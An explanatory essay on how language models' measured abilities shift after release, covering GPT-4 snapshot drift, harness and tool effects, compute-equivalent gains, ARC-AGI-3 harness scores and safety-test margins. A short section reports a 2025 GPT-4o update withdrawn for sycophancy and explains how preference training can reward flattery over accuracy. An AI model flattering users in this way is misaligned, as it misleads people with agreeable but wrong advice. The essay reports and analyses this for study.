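The coding result depends entirely on the scoring. The June snapshot put formatting marks around its code, which probably make it easier to read in a chat window but stop it from running when the whole reply is submitted as code. Chen and colleagues first counted this as failure. In the revision they also scored the code with the extra text removed, and the June snapshot solved 35 of the 50 problems, up from 26. Fifty problems are too few to be confident about a rise of nine, but formatting caused the apparent collapse.

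On the search task, by contrast, the score rose from 1.2% in March to 37.8% in June. The task used a ready-made agent from LangChain, an open-source toolkit, which required the model to write its actions in a particular format. The March snapshot often failed to do this. In the paper's example, it found the right answer, but the agent couldn't parse the reply and returned an error. The June snapshot followed the format more often.

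This is the clearest measurement of how much better GPT-4 became as an agent after launch, because the harness stayed the same and both snapshots were public. It is unclear how much of the gain came from better searching and how much from better formatting. A more forgiving harness would have given the March snapshot a higher score and so shown a smaller improvement. METR also found that LangChain's agent performed noticeably worse than METR's own basic agent with the same model.

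Chen and colleagues suggest that many of the losses came from a decline in following instructions. When they asked for a yes or no in square brackets, compliance fell from 99.5% to 0.5%, largely because the June snapshot capitalised the word. But the June snapshot did better on the search task, which also depended on following a format. OpenAI seems to have made the model better at some formats and worse at others, which is less alarming than a general decline but harder for developers to plan around.

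### Users' votes and monthly records

LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) compares models by human preference, so its results don't depend on parsing answers. Visitors to the public website vote for the better of two models' replies, and LMSYS turns the votes into chess-style ratings. The March snapshot of GPT-4 was rated 1201 and the June snapshot 1152, which means people would prefer the March snapshot about 57% of the time.

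This surprised LMSYS, which proposed two explanations besides a real preference. The Arena's visitors and their questions may have changed after July, and the March snapshot had by then left the site and had never faced the newer models. To check, LMSYS brought the snapshot back and collected 1,000 new votes, and it still did well. GPT-3.5 Turbo showed no such drop between its March and June snapshots (1106 and 1112), so a general change in voting habits is a less likely cause.

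The record for GPT-3.5 is much longer. In *ChatLog*, Tu, Li and colleagues (2023) sent nearly 39,000 questions to the model name *gpt-3.5-turbo* every month from March to September 2023, and another 1,000 every day. They conclude that most of ChatGPT's capabilities improved over time, but in their results table, scores on 16 of the 20 monthly tasks were lower in September than in March, with a median change of about −2 points. The largest fall was on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, from 58% to 44%, mostly in a single month. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 78% to 74%.

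In the daily record, scores jumped around 24 March and again around 28 June, and stayed steady in between. According to LMSYS, the general GPT-4 name switched to the June snapshot on 27 June. The model available through the programming interface was therefore replaced occasionally, and any gradual decline between replacements would have to be in users' impressions or in the ChatGPT product itself.

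Small changes in these records are hard to interpret. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, objects that neither Chen and colleagues nor Tu and colleagues state how small a change their method could detect. The closest thing to a control he finds is a test in which Chen and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same opinion questions twice. The repeat answers differed on 2.8% of questions for the March snapshot and 7.0% for the June snapshot, while 27% of answers differed between the two snapshots. The difference between snapshots is well outside the noise, but a two-point change on one of ChatLog's tasks may not be. The problem did not end with GPT-4, since Kaplan also cites a 2026 study in which ChatGPT-5's balance of harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations reversed within two months under one model name.

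### Little change on the capabilities index

The Epoch Capabilities Index shows no clear gain from the June update, and not much from the next two models either.

| Model | ECI, September 2026 | 90% interval | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (June 2023) | 113.0 | 105.1 to 117.6 | 106 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 | 122 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 121.9 | 116.0 to 124.2 | 120 |
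| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | 126.0 | 120.9 to 127.4 | 125 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 127.6 | 123.0 to 128.8 | 126 |

The later estimates come from Epoch AI's pages for individual models, *GPT-3.5 Turbo (Jun 2023)*, *GPT-4 (Mar 2023)*, *GPT-4 (Jun 2023)* and *GPT-4 Turbo (Apr 2024)*. They put GPT-4's fall between March and June 2023 at 2 points instead of 4. Even a 4-point fall is compatible with no change, since the 90% interval on the difference runs from roughly −11 to +2 if the errors are independent. From March 2023 to April 2024, the gain is 1.4 points in the September data and 4 in the later estimates. Epoch AI puts the pace of the best non-reasoning models at 6 points a year, so the GPT-4 models improved more slowly than that on either set of figures.

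Every benchmark that Epoch AI lists for the June snapshot consists of questions with definite answers. Between the March and June snapshots, scores fell from 86% to 82% on MMLU, from 36% to 31% on the graduate-level science questions of GPQA Diamond, and from 92% to 90% on GSM8K. The March figures for MMLU and GSM8K match those OpenAI published at launch, so a difference in testing method may account for some of the fall. None of these tests requires the model to use a tool, notice an error message or write an action that a harness can read, so a developer could greatly improve all three abilities without changing the index.

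That is one possible explanation for why the index stayed flat while performance on the Wikipedia search task jumped. I would not conclude from it that agents improved broadly over the year.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a time horizon of 3.5 minutes for the March 2023 snapshot of GPT-4 and 3.6 minutes for November's GPT-4 Turbo. On METR's older set of tasks, the figures were 5.4 and 8.5 minutes, so the gain fell from 57% to 3% when METR changed the tasks. GPT-4 Turbo also probably has a different base model, which is why METR left it out of the 2024 experiment.

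### Dividing the credit between model and post-training

METR found that post-training did about as much for GPT-4 as the step up from GPT-3.5 Turbo. How much credit each deserves depends on which change comes first, so the finding alone doesn't justify an even split.

A worked example needs success rates in the basic harness for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, each with and without post-training. METR measured two of these, 5% for GPT-4's base model and 30% for its June snapshot. METR's comparison in the fourth harness implies that GPT-3.5 Turbo would score around 12% there, so 10% is a reasonable guess for the basic harness. METR did not test GPT-3.5 without post-training, but that model would presumably have done worse than GPT-4's base model, say 2%.

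| | Without post-training | With post-training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2% (assumed) | 10% (assumed) |
| GPT-4 | 5% | 30% |

Success rises 28 points from the top left to the bottom right. If the developer changes the base model first, success rises from 2% to 5%, and post-training then raises it to 30%. Post-training accounts for 25 of the 28 points, or 89% of the gain. If post-training comes first, success rises from 2% to 10%, and the better base model then raises it to 30%. In this order, post-training accounts for 8 points, or 29%.

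Both calculations are correct. They differ because the two changes reinforce each other. Post-training adds 8 points to the weaker model and 25 to the stronger one. The extra 17 points appear only when both changes are present, and each calculation counts them toward whichever change comes second. The guess for the untested combination hardly matters, since any value from 0% to 5% leaves the two shares at least 50 percentage points apart.

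*Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) describes the same difficulty in dividing credit between better algorithms, more computation and more data. Its solution is the Shapley decomposition, a method from game theory that averages each factor's contribution over every possible order. With two factors, post-training's share is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(10-2)+(30-5)\big]=16.5 \text{ points}$$

which is 59% of the gain, and the base model gets the other 11.5 points. Applied to the improvement from AlexNet to ResNeXt-101, two image-recognition networks, the method gave 71% of the credit to algorithms and 29% to computation. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) used it as well, and found weak support for the view that computation had mattered more than algorithms since 2014.

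Averaging removes the arbitrary choice of order but not the reinforcement, and the result holds only for the particular start and end points. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) shows how much the choice of those points can matter. It attributes most of the algorithmic progress between 2017 and 2023 to two innovations whose benefit grows with the amount of computation: the switch to the transformer, the type of network behind today's assistants, and a better balance between model size and training data. The compute-equivalent gain from such an innovation grows with the size of the model, so no single figure describes it.

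A model's starting point is more useful than the average gain for predicting how much it will improve next. In June 2023, OpenAI already had a well-trained GPT-4 that scored 30% on METR's tasks. Post-training had added 25 points, but that did not indicate how much another round would add. METR's own attempt to raise the score further, with better tools and a trained network to pick the actions, added 8 points.

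## Tools, prompts and agent software added to a finished model

METR's work on the software around GPT-4, known as its harness, appeared to raise the model's success rate by 8 points, but the true gain may be zero. Such software has made a much larger difference on other tasks, and mathematics is the clearest early example. In March 2023, OpenAI began connecting ChatGPT to outside services through plugins, and it also built two tools of its own, a web browser and a Python interpreter called Code Interpreter.

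### How a tool call works

The harness runs the requests that a model writes and returns the results as text, but the model first needs a list of its tools and how to call them. As OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023) explains, when a user switched on a plugin, OpenAI's software added to the prompt a description of the plugin and instructions for calling it.

In *GPT-4 with Calc*, an experiment from GitHub's research group, GitHub Next, GPT-4 uses a Python interpreter to work out how many years something growing at 30% a year takes to double. GPT-4 writes a line of code that divides the logarithm of 2 by the logarithm of 1.3, and the interpreter runs it and returns 2.64. The software then sends GPT-4 the original question again, with the code and result below it, and this time GPT-4 gives the correct answer.

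A developer can add a tool without changing the model's weights, as long as the model can follow the tool's description well enough to write valid requests. Fine-tuning the model on examples of tool use makes the requests more reliable, but then the gain is not due to the tool alone.

OpenAI's first tools were restricted. The browser could fetch pages but not submit forms. Code Interpreter ran in a sealed environment without internet access. It did keep its state throughout a conversation, so later code could build on earlier results.

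### A problem GPT-4 gets wrong without code

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Challenging Math Word Problems Using GPT-4 Code Interpreter*, tested how much the interpreter helped by restricting its use. One of their problems asks for the sum of the digits of this fraction when written as a decimal:

$$\frac{4321}{5^7 \cdot 2^8}$$

When the prompt ruled out code, the model treated the denominator, $5^7 \cdot 2^8$, as $10^7$ when it is $2 \cdot 10^7$. It therefore got 0.0004321, twice the correct value, and added the digits to get 10.

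The model did no better when allowed a single block of code. Before writing the code, it factorised 4321 as $2^5 \cdot 3^3 \cdot 13$, which equals 11,232. Python then correctly added the digits of the wrong fraction and returned 18.

With no restriction, the model used Python in several short steps. It first worked out that the denominator was $10^7 \cdot 2$, then had Python do the division, which gave 0.00021605. The digits add up to 14, which is right.

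A code interpreter makes the arithmetic reliable, but it can't correct a problem that the model has set up wrongly. Calling the interpreter repeatedly helps, because the model can react to a result that makes no sense. In one example, a model had to calculate how long someone would wait for a bus that comes every 20 minutes. Its code returned −311 minutes and then, after a correction, 331. The model noted each time that the answer was impossible, tried a different approach and reached the correct answer of 18 minutes.

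### How much code helped on MATH

MATH is a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems. In 2023, the scores were as follows.

| System | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 42.2% |
| GPT-4, prompted to reason step by step | 50.4% |
| GPT-4 Code Interpreter | 69.7% |
| The same, prompted to check its answer with code | 73.5% |
| The same, with a weighted vote over 16 attempts | 84.3% |

Zhou and colleagues report that GPT-4 with the interpreter scored 27.5 points higher than plain GPT-4. That gap overstates what the code contributed, since asking the model to reason step by step added 8 points without any code. The two versions of GPT-4 may also have had different weights. OpenAI didn't say in its announcement whether it trained the model to use the interpreter.

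A better comparison tests the same model with and without code. Accuracy rose by 6.9 points when the model was allowed one block of code instead of none, and notably further when use was unrestricted. The tool itself therefore added more than 7 points, though it's hard to say how much more.

Asking the model to check its answer in words made no difference (69.3%), while asking it to check with code added almost 4 points. The code check raised accuracy from 77.2% to 85.6% in number theory, but by only 0.6 points in geometry. The final 11 points in the table came from running the whole procedure 16 times and giving more weight to answers that had passed their checks, so that gain reflects extra inference compute and a method for choosing among the attempts.

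GPT-4 already scored 92.0% on GSM8K, the easier set of school problems, so the interpreter version had little room to improve and scored 92.9%.

A separate test had less favorable results. *Testing GPT-4 with Wolfram Alpha and Code Interpreter plug-ins* (2023) used 105 new science and mathematics problems and attributed many of the failures to wrong analysis. GPT-4 with Code Interpreter solved only 10 of the 32 problems with arbitrary numbers in them. Of the 53 that needed no calculation, it solved 31, and GPT-4 with Wolfram Alpha, a computational search engine, solved 28. The follow-up, *Testing GPT-4-o1-preview on math and science problems* (2024), gave the same problems to OpenAI's first reasoning model, which solved 48 of those 53, a large gain from better training on problems where a calculator could do little to help.

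### Converting gains into training compute

A gain of 7 points on MATH is hard to compare with a gain of 7 points on a coding test. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit. They surveyed what they call post-training enhancements, which include fine-tuning as well as changes that leave the weights alone, and sorted them into five classes:

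- Tools, such as a calculator or a browser.
- Prompting, such as including solved examples in the question.
- Scaffolding, meaning programs that structure the model's work and pass information between copies of it. This is the part of the harness that turns a model into an agent.
- Solution choice, where the model produces several answers and some procedure picks one.
- Data, meaning better material for fine-tuning.

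The unit is the compute-equivalent gain. Take a model trained with an amount of computation $C$ and measure its performance with the enhancement. Then estimate $C'$, the computation that would have been needed to reach the same performance without it. The gain is

$$\text{CEG} = \frac{C'}{C}$$

Toolformer is a convenient example. Its developers took a language model with about 6 billion weights and fine-tuned it to use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar and two other tools. Training the original model had taken about $1.5 \times 10^{22}$ arithmetic operations. GPT-3, which had no tools, took about $3.1 \times 10^{23}$. On benchmarks of facts, mathematics and questions about dates, Toolformer beat GPT-3. A model without tools would therefore have needed more than GPT-3's computation to match it, so

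$$\text{CEG} > \frac{3.1 \times 10^{23}}{1.5 \times 10^{22}} \approx 20$$

The result is a lower bound, because nobody trained a model that exactly matched Toolformer's performance, and it varies by task. On question answering, Toolformer beat a model smaller than GPT-3, which gives a lower bound of 7. On translation, it showed no significant improvement despite having a translation tool, so the gain there is 1.

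The one-time fine-tuning took about $10^{19}$ operations, less than a thousandth of the number used in the original training. It ran for 2,000 steps of 128 text sequences, each 1,024 tokens long, or about 262 million tokens. The estimate assumes roughly six operations per weight per token.

| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as share of training | Running cost, as multiple |
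|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer (tools) | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | 0.1% | 1 |
| Solved examples in the prompt (prompting) | Over 26 on one benchmark, about 2 on others | None | 5 to 50 |
| Step-by-step reasoning (prompting) | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 |
| LATS, a coding agent (scaffolding) | Over 10 | None | 80 |
| Rating 100 attempts and submitting the best (solution choice) | Over 26 on school mathematics | 0.05% | 200 |
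| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific papers (data) | About 5 in science, over 67 in mathematics | 10% | 1 |

Most of the enhancements in the survey improved performance as much as increasing training compute more than 5 times would, and some were equivalent to more than 20 times. Epoch AI's summary under the same title gives a typical range of 5 to 20 times in its introduction and 5 to 30 in its results. The one-time cost was never more than about 10% of the cost of training and was often below 0.1%. Running costs varied much more. For example, rating 100 attempts is expensive because the system has to write and evaluate each one.

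Davidson and colleagues estimate that the computing used to train GPT-4 cost about $50 million. A hundredth of a percent of that is $5,000, so a university group or small company that could never train the model could still afford many of these enhancements.

### Why the gains look larger than they are

Davidson and colleagues relied on published results, mostly from the papers that introduced each technique, and ran no experiments themselves. Researchers tend to choose benchmarks on which their technique does well. They are also more likely to include a comparison with a larger model, which the calculation requires, when the comparison favors their technique.

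The estimated gain from step-by-step reasoning can depend heavily on the models and benchmarks used. The gain of 9 in the table comes from Google's PaLM models, the largest of which had too little training data for its size. Its extra computation improved performance less than it should have, so matching the benefit of a prompt seemed to require much more computation. When Davidson and colleagues repeated the calculation with different models, the gain fell to between 1.2 and 2 on seven of eight benchmarks. Those benchmarks also involved less mathematics, where step-by-step reasoning helps most. On the eighth, the larger model did worse than the smaller one, and the calculation produced a meaningless 0.05.

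The same problem can make a gain look enormous. If extra training computation hardly improves a score, even a modest enhancement will seem equivalent to a huge increase in computation. For the model trained on cleaned scientific papers, fitting a line to the MATH scores gave a gain of 1,700, or 1.2 million when the model also took a majority vote over many answers. Davidson and colleagues consider some of these figures implausible.

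The results for GPT-4 and MATH have the same weakness. The survey estimates that GPT-4 took about ten times as much training computation as GPT-3.5. Zhou and colleagues list GPT-3.5 at 34.1% on MATH and GPT-4 at 42.2%, so a tenfold increase bought about 8 points. If scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of training computation, the 6.9 points from one block of code are worth

$$10^{6.9/8.1} \approx 7$$

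times the training computation. The 27.5 points between plain GPT-4 and the interpreter version are worth about 2,500 times. Both figures describe the same tool on the same benchmark. The first is within the survey's typical range, and the second mostly shows what happens when an exponential magnifies an unfair comparison.

Even an accurate estimate of a tool's benefit may apply only to a narrow set of tasks. A calculator helps a model only with arithmetic, whereas a larger training run tends to improve it at almost everything. A tool that matches the effect of 20 times the training computation on some tasks is therefore much less useful overall than that much extra training. For agents, the benefit often can't be expressed as training computation at all, because a bare model can't browse the web or repair a server, however large it is.

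It is also unclear how the gains combine. Two independent enhancements with a gain of 10 each would give a combined gain of 100, but many enhancements correct the same weaknesses. Step-by-step reasoning and an agent that plans its steps both stop a model from answering too hastily, so the second adds less once the first is in place. Davidson and colleagues suspect such diminishing returns but found few studies that measured enhancements both separately and together.

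### GPT-6 Astra and the missing memory

By 2026, a harness could make a larger difference to a score than Code Interpreter had. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple turn-based games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. Its publisher, ARC Prize, calibrated the games on about 500 members of the public, and humans can solve all of them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports how one of OpenAI's 2026 models did in two harnesses.

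The standard harness works the same way for every developer's models. It carries forward the notes a model writes, but not the rest of its reasoning. The other harness, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, uses features that OpenAI designed for the model. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations to fit in its context window.

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
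|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The best scores in the two harnesses, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings. The difference between the harnesses is 36 points when both use maximum effort and 80 points when both use low effort.

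The Provider Adapter can reasonably be described as removing a handicap. It gives Astra only its own earlier reasoning, whereas an interpreter gives a model reliable arithmetic, which it otherwise lacks. In the standard harness, the model loses its reasoning between moves and has only its notes to go on. The costs also support this view. Most of the prompting, scaffolding and solution-choice enhancements that Davidson and colleagues found use more inference compute to get a better score, but the Provider Adapter cost less at every setting. On games that Astra solved in both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens with the Provider Adapter, presumably because it didn't have to work out the same things again.

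Reasoning effort also made almost no difference to scores in the Provider Adapter. With its earlier reasoning preserved, Astra scored 96.7% at the lowest effort setting, well above its best score without that reasoning. This strongly suggests that the model could already play the games and that the standard harness was lowering its scores.

ARC Prize still has a reasonable argument for keeping the standard harness. The harness supplies all the information needed to solve each game, and ARC Prize believes a future artificial general intelligence should manage under those conditions. Deciding what to write down is a skill, and Astra is evidently worse at it than at playing the games. A shared harness also allows comparisons between models from different companies, which company-specific harnesses do not. ARC Prize now plans to publish scores from both the standard and custom harnesses.

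When measuring improvement after launch, using the same harness throughout matters more than the label. If a tester had run Astra's predecessor in the standard harness and Astra in the Provider Adapter, up to 80 points of the apparent gain could have come from the change of harness. An ill-suited harness similarly distorted GPT-4's search scores in 2023. Users, however, get the model and its software together, so if that software discards the model's reasoning between requests, a fix that preserves it can help them as much as a new model.

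ARC Prize also tried Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, where it could write and run code. For one maze game, the model wrote a route-finder, then added programs to handle combat and moving patrols, and another to check its predictions against what happened. This is the same kind of tool use as Code Interpreter, except that the model built most of the tools itself. ARC Prize treats those results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, because the human players didn't have similar tools.

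### A forecast of future enhancements

A model that never changes will still become more capable if outsiders keep finding enhancements. In *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, Lifland, Becker and Campos (2024) tried to estimate how fast this happens. They were mainly interested in models whose weights are public or stolen, because the developer can no longer control what people add to them.

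They started from the survey's figures, added more techniques and scaled each gain down to a guess for an average task. For example, a browser seemed to improve question answering by a factor of about 20. They treated question answering as two of the five kinds of task they cared about, so they counted the browser's gain as 8. To allow for overlap, they raised each new technique's gain to a power below 1 before multiplying it into the running total for its class. By late 2023, the totals for the survey's five classes were 169 for data, 161 for solution choice, 45 for prompting, 44 for scaffolding and 16 for tools.

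To combine the classes, they sorted the totals from largest to smallest and discounted each one more than the one before:

$$169 \times 161^{0.6} \times 45^{0.36} \times 44^{0.216} \times 16^{0.13} \approx 45{,}000$$

The exponents are successive powers of 0.6, a constant that the forecasters chose largely by judgment. Multiplying the five totals without these exponents would have given about 860 million. The trend in the combined gain since 2020 was a factor of 10 per year.

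The result depends heavily on the constant. Changing it from 0.6 to 0.3 lowers the trend to a factor of about 4 per year, and changing it to 0.8 raises the trend to about 40. Lifland and colleagues consider all of these values defensible and ask readers not to take the central figure too seriously. They also note that part of the trend comes from using more inference compute rather than finding better techniques. They mainly conclude that the question needs experiments, preferably ones that track raw performance on a fixed model instead of compute-equivalent gain.

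That caution seems right, because a total of 45,000 can't apply to every model. Lifland and colleagues themselves argue that no enhancement could make GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, as good as GPT-4 at competitive programming, which would cap GPT-2's gain on that task below 10,000.

The forecast is probably also too high for a newly released assistant. It measures gains over a bare model, so it includes techniques such as training on human feedback, which OpenAI had already applied to GPT-4 before release. METR started from the finished product, and its 8-point gain was about a third of the difference between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. If that difference reflects ten times the training computation, METR's harness was equivalent to only about twice the training computation. This is a rough check, because METR's tasks were harder and it did not try some techniques, but it suggests that developers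 have often already made the easiest gains by launch.

### Safety tests that go out of date

Before releasing a model, developers test whether it could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. If tools and prompts can improve the model later, a reassuring result at launch may not hold. Davidson and colleagues recommend treating any measurement of dangerous capabilities as a lower bound. Developers can allow for later improvement by testing the model with the best enhancements available, leaving a margin below the level they consider dangerous, and testing again.

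Good testing comes first, because a margin can't make up for a badly designed test. A tester who ran Astra at low effort in the standard harness would have recorded 17.5% for a model that could score 98%. The UK's AI Security Institute says in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* that evaluators need to test models at the upper limit of their abilities, since prompts and tools can raise performance after training. Researchers call this work elicitation.

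A safety margin means acting before the model reaches the dangerous level. Anthropic's first safety policy, from 2023, counted a task as passed if the model succeeded 10% of the time, and considered a threshold met if the model passed half the tasks. At a 10% success rate, someone who makes 20 independent attempts has an 88% chance of at least one success. If they can tell which attempt worked, the model is nearly as useful to them as a reliable one. The low pass mark therefore allows for gains from choosing the best of several attempts. It offers less protection against a new tool that raises a success rate from zero to 50%.

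The size of the margin should depend on how often the developer tests again. On Lifland and colleagues' range, enhancements would be equivalent to multiplying the training computation by 4 to 40 after a year, but only by 2 to 6 after six months. A developer that tests twice a year can therefore use a much smaller margin, provided it can still restrict the model after a bad test, as a company that serves the model from its own computers can. A developer that has published the weights can no longer restrict the model, so its margin has to cover every enhancement anyone will ever add.

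The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to carry out a full risk assessment before a model goes on the market and lighter tests throughout its life. Developers must define what triggers the lighter tests, and the code's examples include elapsed time, inference compute and affordances, such as the tools a model can use. More inference compute and new tools can make a model more capable without changing its weights. Developers must also review their whole safety framework at least every 12 months, or sooner if a model's capabilities have changed materially.

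According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the assessment before release must quantify a safety margin that accounts for gaps in the evaluations. The code also requires elicitation methods that are at least state of the art and that match what a malicious user could do. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists the code's examples, which include adjusting inference compute, harnesses, tools, fine-tuning and prompts. It compared these with the published practice of eight developers in November 2025. The measures it found included flexible token limits in tests of cyberattack skills and scoring over five attempts in tests related to weapons.

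A weakness of the code is that the lighter tests after release don't have to meet the standards in the appendix that contains the elicitation requirement. A developer could give its model a powerful new tool, run an automated test with an old harness and see no change. The code requires a broader assessment if the lighter tests, user monitoring or serious incidents give cause for one, but a poorly elicited test is unlikely to do so.

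Companies can also choose whether to sign the EU's Code of Practice. According to *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025), developers may show compliance with the AI Act in other ways, and the Commission could start enforcing the rules for these models from 2 August 2026. METR (2025) has written an example framework for a hypothetical developer, which companies could use as a starting point. It includes state-of-the-art elicitation, safety margins and trigger points for new tests.

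Margins and repeat tests don't apply to the outsiders who make many of the improvements. Some proposals for regulating AI would monitor large training runs, which only a few companies can afford. Davidson and colleagues point out that this monitoring would miss a fine-tuning run that costs a few thousand dollars, as well as any improvement made by writing a better harness, which requires no training run.

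## GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet: a flat and a steep run of updates in 2024

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, and Anthropic launched Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 20 June. Both companies then released new snapshots under the same names. By the end of the year, GPT-4o's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) had barely changed, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's had risen by more than 4 points.

| Snapshot | ECI | 90% interval |
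|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 128.8 | 124.2 to 130.7 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 129.1 | 124.1 to 130.7 |
| GPT-4o, November 2024 | 129.4 | 125.0 to 131.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | 130.0 | Fixed point of the scale |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 | 134.3 | 129.9 to 138.7 |

GPT-4o improved by about 1 point a year and Claude 3.5 Sonnet by about 13. Epoch AI puts the trend for the best non-reasoning models of the period at 6 points a year.

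Claude 3.5 Sonnet probably improved more than GPT-4o, but this isn't certain. If the errors are independent, the 90% interval for GPT-4o's gain is roughly −4 to +6 points. Claude's gain was 3.7 points larger, with a 90% interval for the difference of about −3 to +10, so there is about an 80% chance that Claude improved more. The real chance is probably higher, because errors that the GPT-4o scores share cancel out. GPT-4o's scores are also flat in another edition of the index, at 128, 127 and 129, according to Epoch AI's pages *GPT-4o (Aug 2024)* and *GPT-4o (Nov 2024)*.

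### What OpenAI was trying to improve

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list the ChatGPT update of 12 August 2024 under the heading "Bug fixes and performance improvements". OpenAI was unusually frank about the update, saying that it was not a new frontier-class model, that users tended to prefer it, and that the company couldn't say exactly how the answers differed. Its staff kept adding good data, removing bad data and trying new methods, guided by user feedback and internal tests.

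The later updates had clearer aims. In September OpenAI made GPT-4o better at using uploaded files and remembering key parts of a conversation. In October it trained the model to work with canvas, an editing window beside the chat. In November it updated the model again to make the model's writing more natural and better suited to the audience. Few of these improvements would show up on benchmarks of science, mathematics or code.

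Users' impressions varied. A Tom's Guide reviewer found ChatGPT faster and more creative in August 2024, and built an iPhone app with it in an hour (*Did OpenAI just give ChatGPT a secret upgrade?*, 2024). A reader replied that ChatGPT had trouble that week with creative tasks it used to do easily.

The ECI scores in the table are for the dated snapshots that OpenAI offers to developers, which may differ from the models in ChatGPT. In March 2025, for example, OpenAI updated the model in ChatGPT several weeks before it planned to release a dated version.

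### The November snapshot on science and mathematics

Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, tested the November snapshot within a day of its release. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's latest model may be a regression in performance* (2024) reported that GPT-4o's score had fallen since August from 51% to 39% on the science questions of GPQA Diamond and from 78% to 69% on MATH. Its overall rating now matched that of GPT-4o mini, OpenAI's small, cheap model. Coagulopath's blog post *The Fate of GPT-4o* reviewed the company's results and found the snapshot to be the worst version of GPT-4o on nearly every measure except speed.

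The new snapshot's speed had more than doubled, from about 80 to 180 tokens per second. New OpenAI models often run fast on launch day because the company has set aside spare capacity, but Artificial Analysis had not seen a doubling before. It concluded that the snapshot was probably a smaller model. Because OpenAI had not cut the price, Artificial Analysis advised developers not to switch without careful testing.

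Epoch AI's own tests found a smaller decline. On the hardest level of MATH, GPT-4o scored 51% in May, 53% in August and 50% in November. The 3-point drop from August to November compares with a 9-point drop that Artificial Analysis found on the whole benchmark. The ECI also places the November snapshot 2.5 points above GPT-4o mini. GPT-4o probably did get somewhat worse at science and mathematics in November, but it is unclear by how much, and the ECI is too imprecise to settle it.

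### How approval can rise without ability

In preference training, the network that scores replies learns to predict which of two replies people will choose. Developers commonly use this equation, where $r$ is a reply's score:

$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The equation has no term for correctness. Correctness raises the score only as far as people notice it, and anything else that makes people prefer an answer, such as warmth, length or layout, also raises the score.

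Suppose an update makes a model less accurate but more pleasant to read. Out of 100 questions, the old version alone is right on 10 and the new version alone on 4. On the other 86, both are right or both are wrong. Voters notice which answer is correct on half of those 14 questions, which gives the old version 5 votes and the new one 2. They decide the remaining 93 on style and choose the new version 60% of the time, which adds about 56 votes. The new version wins by 58 to 42, although its accuracy has fallen by 6 percentage points.

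Preference votes are still useful evidence about writing, because a letter has no answer key and its quality depends largely on whether readers like it. GPT-4o could therefore have become a better writer, as OpenAI claimed, while scoring worse on GPQA. Votes are much weaker evidence about medical advice or a proof, because the voter often can't check the answer.

### The update OpenAI withdrew

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update meant to make the model better at solving science and mathematics problems and guiding conversations towards productive outcomes. Four days later, OpenAI reversed the update because the model had become too agreeable, or sycophantic.

 

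Users enjoy agreement immediately, but the harm from bad advice may appear weeks later, after they have rated the reply. Developers who compare versions by user preference can therefore mistake growing flattery for improvement. OpenAI also withdrew an update to o4-mini, a small reasoning model, in June 2025. The company had meant to improve the length of the model's answers, but within a week its automated monitoring detected an increase in content flags.

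After GPT-4o's flat 2024, OpenAI reported gains on GPQA, MATH and MMLU in January 2025, though the release note doesn't include scores. This suggests that the model had not reached its limit in 2024. The January update also moved the end of the training data from November 2023 to June 2024 and made GPT-4o use more emoji. Early testers of the March version noticed fewer emoji.

### Claude 3.5 Sonnet's October update

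Anthropic released its update on 22 October 2024 at the same price and speed as the June snapshot, according to its *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024). The scores below come from Anthropic's *Model Card Addendum*.

| Test | June | October |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 33.4% | 49.0% |
| Anthropic's internal test of coding agents | 64% | 78% |
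| TAU-bench, retail customer service | 62.6% | 69.2% |
| TAU-bench, airline customer service | 36.0% | 46.0% |
| GPQA Diamond | 59.4% | 65.0% |
| MATH | 71.1% | 78.3% |
| HumanEval (short Python functions) | 92.0% | 93.7% |
| MMLU, with five examples and written reasoning | 90.4% | 90.5% |

The largest gains were in agent work. In SWE-bench Verified, the model receives a reported problem from an open-source Python project. It searches and edits the code, then submits a fix, which the benchmark checks with tests the model can't see. The October snapshot beat both the previous best result on the public leaderboard, 45.2%, and OpenAI's new reasoning model, o1-preview.

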